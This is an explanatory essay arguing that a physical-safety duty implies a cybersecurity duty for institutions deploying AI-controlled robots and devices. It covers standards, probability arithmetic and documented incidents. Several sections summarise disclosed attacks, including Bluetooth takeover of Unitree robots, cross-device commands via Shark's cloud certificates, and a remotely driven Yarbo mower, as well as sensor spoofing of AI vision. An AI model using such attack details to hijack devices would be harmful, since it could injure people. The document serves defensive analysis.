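# Cybersecurity duties for institutions that develop or deploy AI controlling physical devices

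## What is the duty, and where does it come from?

AI systems now control robots, vehicles, medical devices and industrial machinery. Someone who takes over a device's software can make it move when it should stay still, or keep driving when a person is in its path. The cybersecurity duty requires institutions that build or deploy these AI systems to protect them, and the devices they control, against hostile actors.

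*Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) states the duty in general terms: "Institutions must secure AI systems against cybersecurity threats." This is the Cybersecurity Obligation, one of the document's twelve principles for the design and use of AI. The Public Voice, a civil society coalition, released the guidelines in Brussels on 23 October 2018. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research centre in Washington, established the coalition in 1996. The other principle that matters most for physical devices is the Public Safety Obligation, which requires institutions to assess the risks to public safety when AI directs or controls such devices, and to put safety controls in place.

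The Guidelines list these obligations without connecting them. A companion text, The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018), explains the connection. It bases the Public Safety Obligation on the fact that AI systems control devices in the physical world, and says that the Cybersecurity Obligation "follows from the Public Safety Obligation" because hostile actors may target even a well-designed system.

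Spelled out, the memorandum's argument is roughly that a device that moves can injure people or damage property, so the institution behind it has a physical safety duty to assess and reduce that risk. Careful design prevents many accidents but does much less against someone deliberately looking for a way to make the device misbehave, so an institution that stopped at careful design would leave part of the risk in place. The memorandum contains no further argument, and whether the inference holds is a separate question.

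### What the wording covers

The Cybersecurity Obligation applies to every AI system, but the memorandum's reason for it covers only systems that act on the physical world, such as robots and insulin pumps. Applying the duty to a program that scores loan applications would need another justification, such as protecting personal data.

The wording also varies in strength. The Guidelines require institutions to "secure" their systems, which, taken literally, is a result nobody can guarantee. In the memorandum, The Public Voice asked only that those who develop and deploy AI take the risk of attack into account. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the National Science Foundation* (2018), filed three days after the Brussels announcement, falls between the two. It describes the "minimization and active management" of such risks as a critical obligation. EPIC's version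 is the most workable of the three because outsiders can check the conduct it requires. EPIC also singled out autonomous weapons and vehicles, and technologies that connect to the human body or sit inside it.

The Public Voice also chose the word "institution" over the more familiar "organization" to stress that the obligations are permanent and ongoing. It took the pairing of institutions with individuals from data protection, where rules on the fair handling of personal information give obligations to institutions and rights to individuals. Ongoing obligations matter for cybersecurity because people keep finding weaknesses in software for years after its release, and a duty that ended at the sale would miss most of that period. A device that was well protected on delivery can become easy to attack even if the device itself hasn't changed.

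### Who stands behind the Guidelines, and whether they bind anyone

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP)'s *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023) credits the Guidelines to computer scientists, human rights experts, NGO advocates and scientific societies. More than 150 experts and 40 NGOs from 30 countries had endorsed them on the day of their release, according to EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018). Signatories included the American Association for the Advancement of Science and BEUC, the European consumer organisation. Giovanni Buttarelli, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, endorsed them the same day. CAIDP reopened the text for signature in October 2023, on the Guidelines' fifth anniversary.

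The Guidelines are not law. A coalition of private bodies wrote them, and no legislature or treaty conference has given them legal force as they stand. The Guidelines call for their own adoption in ethical standards, national law, international agreements and the design of systems. For example, in an October 2018 filing, EPIC urged the National Science Foundation, a US research agency, to adopt the Guidelines formally and enforce them across the work it funds.

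The influence of the Guidelines is harder to measure. CAIDP wrote in 2023 that national laws and international frameworks had since adopted many of the principles. But CAIDP promotes the Guidelines, and a law may resemble a principle without being based on it. Tech Policy Press' *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* reports that CAIDP also uses the Guidelines, alongside the OECD and UNESCO AI principles, to rate countries' AI policies. The Guidelines are best read as a short statement of institutions' duties. The binding versions of the cybersecurity duty are in statutes and regulations, which have their own wording and history.

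### From sensor to actuator

The duty protects operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical processes. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the basic arrangement as a loop. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the measurement to a controller, which compares it with a target value and works out a command. An actuator, such as a motor, valve or switch, carries out the command. This changes the process, and the sensor measures again. In a car's cruise control, for example, the measurement is road speed and the actuator is the throttle.

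AI adds a step between the sensor and the controller. In many new robots, that step is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and natural-language instructions into movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model trained to produce robot actions directly.

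*Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) describes how current vision-language-action (VLA) models work. The first stage interprets the camera images and the instruction. The second uses that interpretation to produce a batch of 10 to 50 future movements, usually in five to ten rounds of refinement. The robot performs the batch, takes fresh images and calls the model again. One such model, π0, runs about twice a second and needs at most a tenth of a second for each answer. Between calls, the robot acts on images up to half a second old, or somewhat older. A robot base rolling at one metre per second covers half a metre in half a second.

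*SoK* (Gong, Chen et al., 2026), a review of 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that run on large AI models, places a conventional control module between the VLA model and the motors. This module checks the movement the model has chosen against the robot's current position and physical limits, then converts it into commands the joints can follow. Control engineers will recognise this as a nested loop, in which the VLA model has taken over the slower outer loop that sets the target for the faster inner one.

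The full chain therefore runs from sensor to model to controller to actuator, and through the physical world back to the sensor. The return path matters for security because a small error at one step changes what the robot senses at the next, and the error can grow over a long task (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*).

This chain relies on networks in more places than a buyer might expect. Inside the robot, software called middleware carries messages between components. The chain often also uses the site's own network, because the model may run on a server elsewhere in the building. Adamopoulos and colleagues explain that powerful graphics processors are too heavy, expensive and power-hungry to put on a robot, and that running the model on board can cut battery life by up to 45%. In their largest experiment, one server with four graphics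 processors ran eight different models for up to 64 robots and met the deadline for 98% of requests. In a design like this, one server steers dozens of robots over Wi-Fi, receiving their images and sending movements back to their controllers.

The fleet service is further out. It is the online service through which a maker or operator sends commands and updates to many devices, and it usually collects operating data from them as well. It can reach the chain at almost any point, since an update can replace the model, the controller's software or the settings of either. Remote diagnostic and maintenance tools, which NIST counts among the ordinary parts of an OT system, are another way into the chain.

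Older industrial systems had fewer such openings because they ran in isolation, on specialised hardware with proprietary protocols. NIST explains that operators gave up much of this isolation when they adopted standard computers and network protocols to gain remote access and connect to business systems. Wireless links also allow an attacker to interfere with equipment from nearby without touching it.

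### Safety and security, hazard and threat

Engineers use "safety" for freedom from injury and damage whatever the cause, and "security" for protection against people who intend harm. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that fails to notice an obstacle. If the robot's vision system makes a mistake, that is a safety failure. If someone has put up a printed pattern designed to make the vision system miss the obstacle, the collision is just as bad, but an attack caused it. Liu and colleagues call the second case a "security-induced safety failure".

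An AI system can have either safety or security without the other. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) gives the examples of an autonomous vehicle that is safe under normal conditions but vulnerable to remote hacking, and a medical AI system that resists data breaches but is unsafe because of biases in the model. A good accident record is therefore weak evidence of security, at least until somebody has tried to attack the system.

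The same distinction separates hazards from threats. A hazard is a state of the device or its surroundings, however it arose, that can lead to injury, such as a worker standing within reach of a moving arm. A threat is a way a hostile actor could cause harm. For example, an outsider with a stolen password could log in to the fleet service and raise a robot's speed limit. Threats to physical devices usually cause harm through hazards, in this case a robot moving too fast near a person.

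Sources differ in how they use "threat" and "safety". NIST counts natural disasters and human error among the sources of threats to operational technology, so its notion of a threat is much broader than an attack. Gong and colleagues treat physical injury as a consequence of security and privacy risks, not safety as a separate field. That suits a survey of attacks, but it would be a poor fit for a factory, where most hazards don't involve an attacker.

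### Developers, integrators and deployers

Three kinds of institution share the work of securing a device:

- A **developer** builds the model, the device or the product that combines them. One robot may have several developers, for instance a company that trains the model and another that makes the arm.
- An **integrator** assembles devices, software and safeguards into a working installation.
- A **deployer** puts the device to use and runs the site and network around it.

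The Public Voice placed the primary responsibility for AI systems on institutions that "fund, develop, and deploy" them. That list does not mention integrators, although NIST includes them in the intended audience of its guide, along with vendors and the administrators who install security patches. The omission leaves a gap because integrators often decide which network a robot joins and how close to people it may work.

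One company can also hold more than one role, and commercial arrangements can shift work between roles. GXO, a logistics company, and Apptronik, a robot maker, plan to bring up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoid robots into warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). GXO is the deployer and Apptronik the developer. The agreement follows a "robotics-as-a-service" model, in which a customer typically pays to use robots that the supplier maintains. The developer then stays involved in running the robots day to day, and keeps some of the access that would have passed to the customer in an outright sale.

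### A warehouse robot

A hypothetical robot in a distribution warehouse brings these parts together. It has an arm with a gripper, mounted on a wheeled base. It drives along the aisles, takes goods from the shelves and places them in boxes, and workers on foot use the same aisles. Such a machine is realistic today. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the robotics company Nomagic runs a VLA model in live warehouses and credits it with halving how often staff had to step in.

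Cameras on the robot's arm and base supply images, and the warehouse's order software supplies a written instruction, such as "pick up the red carton and put it in the box." Both go over Wi-Fi to a server in the building, where a VLA model turns them into a batch of movements. The server sends the batch to the robot, where a controller converts the movements into commands for the wheels and joints.

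The robot's maker operates the fleet service over the internet. The service assigns jobs to robots, distributes new versions of the model and the other software, and collects operating data. The maker's technicians also use it to connect to faulty robots.

A separate safety controller, a small computer with a fixed program and no AI, has its own laser scanner near the floor. When the scanner detects a person in an outer zone, the controller slows the robot. When a person enters the inner zone or presses an emergency stop button, the controller halts the wheels and the arm, whatever the VLA model has commanded. A technician can change the zone sizes and speed limits through a maintenance connection.

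The robot's maker is a developer. So is the company that trained the original VLA model, which the robot's maker adapted to warehouse work. An integrator installed the robots, connected them to the building's network and chose the safety controller's first settings. The deployer is the logistics company that runs the warehouse. It manages the Wi-Fi and staff accounts, and decides who may walk in the aisles while the robots are working.

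## Why does a duty of physical safety imply a duty of cybersecurity?

The Public Voice derived one duty from the other in a single sentence, which leaves most of the steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. An institution must keep the risk that its device injures people at an acceptable level.
2. Its case that the risk is acceptable assumes that commands, limits and sensor readings are genuine.
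3. A hostile actor can make those assumptions false.
4. Interference of this kind is foreseeable.

If all four hold, the institution can't meet its physical safety duty without protecting the device against hostile actors. They hold for most connected devices that are strong or fast enough to hurt someone. But the resulting duty is narrower than the one in the Guidelines.

### Testing the premises

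The first premise restates the physical safety duty. The only part open to dispute is whether "risk" includes injuries that someone causes on purpose. Engineers long worked as if it didn't. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Code of Practice Cyber Security and Safety* (2020), produced with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that safety engineers were commonly and explicitly told to exclude malicious action. That was a division of labour between two professions, and it has little bearing on who deserves protection, since the injury is the same whether or not someone intended it. *Inadequate Risk Analysis Might Jeopardize The Functional Safety of Modern Systems* (2018), which applied a machine safety standard and a security standard to a real industrial system, argues that hazard analysis must now cover intentional misuse as well as failures and foreseeable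 misuse.

The second premise concerns the safety case, a structured argument that links claims about a system's safety to evidence. For the warehouse robot, the main claim might be that the robot stops before it reaches a worker. The evidence would include tests of the laser scanner and measurements of braking distance. This evidence gives the claim little support unless the safety controller still holds the zone sizes that the integrator chose and the readings it receives come from the scanner. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) notes that safety cases often leave assumptions about the system's environment implicit.

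Some technical specifications openly assume that security is already in place. The OPC Foundation's *Security policy*, a clause in a specification for safety communication between industrial machines, assumes that the underlying mechanisms "already provide adequate security". In other cases, the assumption is implicit in how engineers estimate errors. Safety messages typically carry a check value calculated from their contents, and the receiver rejects a message if the two don't match. *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain* (2022) explains that engineers typically use a model of random noise to estimate how many errors will go undetected. Noise rarely produces a false message with a matching check value, but someone who knows the formula can produce one every time if it requires no secret key.

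For the third premise, *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, by the safety specialist Peter Bernard Ladkin (2017), identifies three ways an intruder can undo a safety analysis: creating a hazard, making a known hazard more frequent, or stopping a safety function from working. In the warehouse, that could mean driving the robot at a worker, sending it down a crowded aisle fifty times a day instead of once, or shrinking the scanner's inner zone to a few centimetres. An intruder can also use a safety function to cause harm. Guidance from the University of York points out that false data could make a vehicle brake suddenly in the middle of a road junction.

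The third premise has exceptions. For example, if a gripper's hardware is too weak to bruise a finger, changing its software will not make it stronger. Where physical limits like this rule out serious injury, the safety argument for cybersecurity mostly does not apply.

The fourth premise requires only that a competent institution could expect this type of event, not that it could predict the culprit, date or method. IET cites TRITON, malicious software discovered in 2017 that targeted a widely used industrial safety controller, as evidence that attacks on safety equipment do happen. It also warns that foreseeability changes over time. An attack that once needed a state's resources can become feasible for unskilled people as knowledge and tools spread, sometimes very quickly. A developer who reasonably dismissed an attack as far-fetched at launch may not be able to reasonably dismiss it two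 years later.

An institution that has ignored attackers has no good grounds for calling the remaining risk acceptable. As the IET puts it, if the technology isn't secure, "you can't be confident it's safe". The UK's National Protective Security Authority likewise calls a safety case that leaves out security "incomplete and unconvincing" in *Security-informed safety* (2023). The argument doesn't require the stronger claim in Bloomfield and colleagues' subtitle, "If it's not secure, it's not safe", which is too strong if taken literally because an unprotected robot might never be attacked.

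### Why the arithmetic of random failure breaks down

Safety engineers often support a safety case by multiplying probabilities. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA), widely used in the process industries, starts with the number of demands expected in a year. A demand is a dangerous situation that requires the protections to act. LOPA multiplies that number by the chance that every protection fails at once.

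Suppose the warehouse robot has two protections against hitting a worker: software that uses the cameras to steer around people, and the separate safety controller with its laser scanner. Suppose also that each fails once in 100 demands, where a demand is an event such as a worker stepping out from behind a shelf. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 demands. With one demand a year, the expected number of accidents is 0.0001 a year.

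Suppose there is also a 0.01 chance each year that an intruder takes over the robot's main software through the fleet service, and a one in four chance that the intruder then reaches the safety controller through the controller's maintenance connection. The yearly chance of losing both protections this way is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. The intruder doesn't have to wait for a worker to step out, because the robot will go wherever the intruder sends it. If every such attack ends in one accident, the expected number of accidents rises to 0.0026 a year, 26 times the original figure.

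| Invented case | Accidents a year from random failure | Accidents a year from attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Attacker added | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 |
| Attacker, each protection ten times more reliable | 0.000001 | 0.0025 | 0.002501 |
| Attacker, chance of attack halved | 0.0001 | 0.00125 | 0.00135 |

Making both protections ten times more reliable could be expensive and would cut the total by less than 4%, so a company that spent its whole safety budget on better hardware would hardly make its workers safer. Halving the chance of a successful attack would cut the total by almost half.

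The method fails here because an attacker controls when a demand occurs and whether the protections fail together, both of which the method treats as matters of chance. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) traces the second problem to the data link that many industrial plants have between the ordinary control system and the safety system. Engineers keep the two systems physically separate, with their own sensors, computers and valves, so it is reasonable to treat physical faults as independent. But an attacker who has taken over the control system can use the link to reach the safety system, which trusts messages from the control system.

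Their formula for the chance of losing both systems is fairly simple if attacks can cross the link in only one direction. Let *c* be the chance that an attacker breaks into the control system, *d* the chance of breaking into the safety system directly, and *k* the chance of crossing from the first to the second:

chance of losing both = *c* × (*d* + *k* − *d* × *k*)

If the link is absent or fully secured, *k* is zero and the formula becomes *c* × *d*, the usual product for independent events. The warehouse example uses *c* = 0.01, *k* = 0.25 and, for simplicity, *d* = 0.

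Protections can also share a weakness when no attacker is involved. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety at particle accelerators, lists a common power supply, network or maintenance procedure among the possible causes of joint failure. It shows that even a small shared cause can account for most of the chance that protections fail together. An attacker makes this worse by searching for whatever the protections have in common.

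One attempt to fix the mathematics, *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025), links cyberattacks and functional failures in connected vehicles through a copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one. However, the model assumes that the effect on safety stays constant after a break-in, and it excludes persistent attacks meant to cause physical damage, the attacks that matter most for this argument.

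Ladkin's *The Notion of Security Risk* argues that engineers can't estimate the likelihood of an attack the way they estimate how often a component fails, by watching many of them. Whether someone decides to attack depends on motive and opportunity, which engineering can't measure. Ladkin proposes grading a weakness by how many barriers remain before someone can use it. At the lowest of five levels, nobody knows that the weakness exists. At the second it is known, at the third someone has developed a way to exploit it, and at the fourth there is a route into the particular system. At the highest level, the hostile code is already installed.

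Ladkin is right that nobody could measure the 0.0025 in the warehouse example, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that figure. Attacks outweigh random failures if their yearly chance exceeds 0.0001, or one in 10,000. To leave attackers out of the calculation, the logistics company would need good evidence that the chance was well below that, and it is hard to see where it would get such evidence.

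### How safety standards treat malicious acts

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general international standard for electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions. It quantifies random hardware failures. For a safety function that acts only on demand, a single system can claim at best an average of one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands. Failures from mistakes in design or software are harder to quantify, because they happen whenever the right conditions arise. The draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that the probability of these systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The standard instead sets requirements for avoiding and controlling such mistakes, and allows a developer that meets all of its requirements to claim the target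 figure.

IET points out that the resulting safety rating is based purely on hardware reliability, so a buyer can't treat a high rating as a measure of resistance to attack.

The 2010 edition requires the hazard analysis to cover reasonably foreseeable malicious or unauthorised action. If the analysis finds a security threat, the standard recommends a further analysis and refers readers to IEC 62443, a separate series on industrial security. Ladkin objected that none of this requires any specific action to improve cybersecurity. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, goes further by requiring a security risk assessment of the safety system and a design that can withstand the risks identified. Ladkin still judged both standards too weak to remove the vulnerabilities that researchers had recorded at nuclear power plants, such as unchanged factory passwords.

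The 2025 draft keeps malicious acts in the hazard analysis but leaves precautions against them outside the standard's scope. Even so, it calls protective measures "essential" once an assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable cyber risk. Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) still limits its binding requirements on malicious action to the hazard and risk analysis. In effect, IEC accepts that a duty of safety implies a duty of security, but leaves most of the resulting work to other standards.

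### Objections

Blaming someone who hijacks a robot to hurt people doesn't free the institution whose robot was hijacked from a duty to take precautions. In 2015, a suicidal co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit of an Airbus A320 and deliberately flew it into the ground. IET uses the case, which didn't involve hacking, to show how safety and security controls interact. The co-pilot was responsible for the crash, but passengers can't vet pilots themselves and depend on airlines to do it. The aviation industry responded with new safety controls, including closer attention to pilots' mental health and a requirement for two crew members on the flight deck at all times.

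Workers in a warehouse are in much the same position. They can't change the robot's passwords or inspect its updates, while the maker and the logistics company can. These institutions also chose to put a powerful machine near people. The attacker's guilt affects how much blame the institution deserves and who should pay for an injury, but it doesn't remove the institution's duty to take precautions beforehand.

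A duty to stop attackers need not be endless, even though they can always invent something new, because safety duties already have a way of dealing with risks that nobody can eliminate. UK law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means weighing each risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. Bloomfield and colleagues use a similar boundary, the "design basis", which is the set of threats and events that engineers design a system to withstand. Handling threats beyond it, including unknown ones, requires the ability to adapt and recover.

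The objection does expose a difficulty in showing that protection against cyberattack is good enough to meet the UK test. The IET acknowledged that no published guidance explained how to do this, and Bloomfield and colleagues expected it to be "problematical". What counts as good enough also changes as attackers improve, so an institution has to keep checking whether its protection still meets the test.

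Deriving the duty from safety also affects how far an institution must reduce cybersecurity risk. According to IET, the owner of an ordinary cybersecurity risk often decides how much of it to tolerate and has no obligation to reduce it further. The UK safety test is stricter because it requires any further reduction that is reasonably practicable. If cybersecurity is part of the physical safety duty, the stricter test should apply wherever an attack could injure someone. If reasonable measures still leave too much risk, the institution can decline to deploy the device. The Public Voice took this position in its memorandum, stating that a project should not go ahead if an assessment reveals substantial safety or cybersecurity risks.

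Contrary to a third objection, a device without a network connection still needs security, though isolation helps. Ladkin accepts that an attacker can't install hostile code on an isolated system if access is strictly enforced and the system has no way to take in outside material, but few working systems meet those conditions. Ladkin's examples from nuclear plants include staff charging phones from USB ports in the control room and undocumented internet connections. Stuxnet, the malicious software found in 2010, reached an isolated Iranian nuclear facility, apparently on a USB stick.

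An air gap can't fully protect a robot that uses AI to interpret its surroundings, because the robot must take in information from the world to work. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how false signals can impair a laser scanner's detection of obstacles or corrupt a position obtained from satellite navigation. Neither attack requires logging in to a system. Disconnecting a warehouse robot from the internet would remove some routes for an attacker, but someone in the aisle could still try to deceive its sensors. The company using it would also have to make sure that a technician's laptop didn't reconnect it without anyone noticing.

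### What the derivation leaves out

Even for a device that can injure people, some attacks put nobody in physical danger. A competitor might copy the warehouse robot's VLA model weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and use them to build a rival product. An intruder might download camera footage of the workers. The first theft causes a commercial loss and the second invades the workers' privacy, but neither changes how the robot moves. The Guidelines' wording covers both thefts, but the argument from physical safety applies only if the stolen material later helps someone cause an injury.

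Bloomfield and colleagues give two reasons to protect confidential information. It may be valuable in itself, and it may help someone carry out a later attack. Both reasons could apply to a model's weights. An attacker with a stolen copy could search in private for images that make the model misjudge a scene, then use them on the real robot. Keeping the weights secret is therefore partly a safety measure, and how much it matters for safety depends on how much the theft would help such an attacker.

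Tantawy and colleagues leave theft out of their calculations. They reason that most of the information is already available on a company's office network, so someone who goes on to break into the control network probably wants to interfere with the physical process. That may be reasonable for a chemical plant, but it is less convincing for a robot whose most valuable secret may be the model on the server that controls it.

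Safety standards make a similar distinction. *Safety of machinery* (2023), an international specification on security for machines' safety controls, excludes threats that don't affect safety. BSI's *Safety of machinery* page refers readers to IEC 62443 for attacks that affect only productivity, performance or quality. Whether an attack threatens safety depends on the device as well as the attack. An attack that stops a warehouse robot may only delay parcels, but one that stops an insulin pump could kill its user.

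The derived duty also covers physical tampering, which people don't usually think of as a cybersecurity problem, because someone who cuts a wire or bypasses a safety switch by hand can make a robot just as dangerous to a worker as a hacker can. The 2023 machinery specification, however, excludes this kind of tampering.

The rest of the Cybersecurity Obligation needs other justifications, such as privacy for protecting the camera footage and property rights for protecting the model. The memorandum also contains the more general principle that AI systems should "do no harm" to the people whose rights they affect. This principle could support the wider duty, though The Public Voice did not use it to justify the Cybersecurity Obligation.

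## Have hacked devices hurt anyone, and how exposed are they?

Hacked devices have hurt people, but very few cases are on record. In 2008, a 14-year-old boy in Łódź, Poland, adapted a television remote control to switch the points on the city's tram lines. Four trams derailed and twelve people were injured, according to press reports at the time. There is no well-documented case so far of an attacker injuring someone with a hijacked AI-controlled robot.

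The argument from safety requires that attacks be foreseeable, and evidence other than injuries can help show this. Attackers have damaged or shut down industrial equipment, so some people are clearly willing and able to interfere with physical machines. Researchers have taken over robots they bought themselves, which proves that such attacks are possible but not that anyone else is attempting them. Counts of published flaws show which weaknesses recur, but they are little evidence of how often anyone uses them.

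### Attacks on industrial equipment

The malicious software Stuxnet reached Iran's isolated nuclear facility at Natanz. It sent commands that changed the speed of the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and it replaced the measurements shown to operators with recordings of normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. No injuries were reported.

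In 2017, the attackers behind Triton broke into a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety controllers, whose only purpose is to prevent disasters. That August, some of the controllers detected a fault in their own programs, entered their safe state and stopped the plant, which led investigators to the intruders. FireEye, a security company that investigated, concluded that the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident while working towards the ability to do physical damage, so their mistake is probably part of the reason nobody was hurt.

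Attacks on energy and water systems have continued. In April 2025, hackers got into the controls of a small dam at Bremanger in western Norway and fully opened a valve. About 500 extra litres of water a second ran out for four hours before anyone noticed. No one was hurt, because the river below could carry far more water. Norway's security police later blamed pro-Russian hackers.

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, found that they had damaged controllers at the substations connecting the farms to the grid. The grid operator lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked a program meant to erase the company's computers. Customers lost neither heat nor power.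 In Lviv, Ukraine, however, a January 2024 attack on a heating company's controllers left more than 600 apartment buildings without heating for about two days in freezing weather.

None of these attacks involved AI, so they are only indirect evidence about AI-controlled robots. But they show that hostile actors will interfere with physical equipment when they can reach it, sometimes by very simple means. Weak or default passwords helped the attackers in both Norway and Poland. The Polish case is the closest to an attack on a fleet of robots, because the attackers hit dozens of sites on the same day through similar equipment.

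### From the Jeep to humanoid robots

In the best-known demonstration on a vehicle, in 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee through its mobile data connection while a *Wired* journalist was driving it on a highway. They disabled the transmission, so pressing the accelerator had no effect. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The hack is poor evidence about new cars, because carmakers have had more than a decade to respond, but it showed that an intruder could get from a vehicle's entertainment system to the parts that make it move.

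Researchers found comparable ways to hack robots in 2026. In August, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published a way to take full control of the EDU version of the Unitree G1 from Bluetooth range, without pairing with the robot or knowing a password. The G1 is a humanoid robot that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg) and costs around $20,000. The work took about three months, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026).

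The attack combined several weaknesses. The robot sent any nearby device an encrypted copy of the key that protects its setup functions. Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt this copy, but it did so for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether that person owned the robot. The key gave access to the robot's Wi-Fi setup program, where a programming error let the attacker run commands on the computer that controls the robot's movement.

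Laflamme also showed that a hijacked G1 could take over another within Bluetooth range. The test used two robots in one room (The Hacker News, *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026), so it is unclear how far such an attack would spread through a warehouse full of robots.

Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published. The check stopped the attack as demonstrated, but The Hacker News reported that it could still work for someone who had an account linked to the robot or already had the robot's key. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it. Owners who never install the update have only the cloud check to protect them.

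Laflamme warns that an intruder could switch off the G1's collision detection and let the robot run into a child. This is a reasonable inference from having full control of the movement computer. It would be weaker for a machine with a separate safety controller, like the warehouse robot, because the intruder would have to defeat that controller too.

The G1 findings were the third set of serious flaws in Unitree robots to become public within a year. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth function used to set up Wi-Fi on four Unitree models, including the G1. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* quotes their warning that an attack using the flaw could spread from robot to robot "without user intervention". In February 2026, *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) described two ways to take over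 Unitree's Go2 robot dog. Laflamme and a colleague found them during a week of work on a robot they had bought. One let anyone who could reach the robot's internal messaging network run programs on the robot without logging in. The other exploited the same component by a different route and worked on a later software version.

This history makes Unitree's quick response to the latest report less reassuring. The company fixed the ownership check within about two months and paid Laflamme for the findings. But Bluetooth setup was a way into the G1 in both 2025 and 2026, which suggests that Unitree has repaired individual flaws without addressing the design decisions behind them.

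### When one device gives access to a fleet

An attacker who uses Bluetooth has to get near the target robot or another robot that can pass the attack on. A flaw in a fleet service can remove the need to be nearby.

Each Shark robot vacuum carries a digital certificate, a file that identifies it to the company's cloud service. A researcher known as tokay0 found that the service did not restrict each certificate to its own vacuum, so a certificate taken from one could send commands to others. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that tokay0 tested this only on vacuums he had bought. With a certificate from one model, he ran commands on a second model and watched live video from its camera. The affected vacuums stored maps of the home and unencrypted Wi-Fi passwords. CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code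 execution* reports that he could also steer the second vacuum.

To estimate how many vacuums had the problem, tokay0 watched traffic in one region of the cloud service for 24 hours. He saw 1,517,605 serial numbers, and 673,816 of those vacuums replied to a harmless test message. CyberInsider describes them as apparently vulnerable, but Tom's Hardware notes that tokay0 saw them respond and did not test or compromise them. The demonstration covers two vacuums, and the 673,816 figure is an estimate of how many others a similar attack might have reached. Some vacuums may have been safe, since tokay0 found one with older firmware and stricter permissions.

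SharkNinja, the manufacturer, learned of the flaw on 1 March 2026 and missed the 10 July completion date it had given the researcher. The researcher published on 13 July. According to Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, the company fixed the problem on 20 July, 141 days after the report and seven days after publication. The repair took place entirely in the cloud service. This is an advantage of a fleet service, since owners had nothing to install, but it also meant they could do little to protect themselves in the meantime except disconnect their vacuums.

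Rogerson quotes Edwin Shuttleworth of Finite State, a security company, who calls the flaw "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what they may do. Shark's service identified the vacuum that was connecting but did not limit what it could control. Unitree's cloud service had much the same flaw, because it accepted a valid account without checking whose robot was involved. The service for DJI's Romo vacuums also had this kind of flaw, found in February 2026, which exposed camera feeds and floor plans from about 6,700 machines.

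A hijacked vacuum cleaner mainly threatens privacy, because it is too light and slow to do much physical harm. The same kind of weakness matters much more in a robot lawnmower. Makris, one of the researchers behind the 2025 Unitree findings, found that Yarbo's garden robots all shared one built-in administrator password and that access to one robot effectively gave access to the worldwide fleet, according to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026). Fox News' *Robot mower flaw could open home network* puts the number of affected robots at roughly 6,000. Yarbo accepted the main technical findings and began releasing fixes.

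Makris demonstrated the danger by remotely driving a mower in the United States from Germany at Sean Hollister, a reporter for *The Verge*, who was lying on the ground. Accounts differ on what happened. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026) describes a near miss, while Landymore, in *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man*, quotes Hollister saying that the machine started to climb onto him. Malwarebytes reports that Makris had the mower run over Makris himself, which doesn't fit Hollister's first-hand account. In every account, someone on another continent moved a heavy machine with blades into contact with a person, or very close to it. This is the most direct evidence of a risk of injury among the robot demonstrations of 2026.

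### A robot dog without a login

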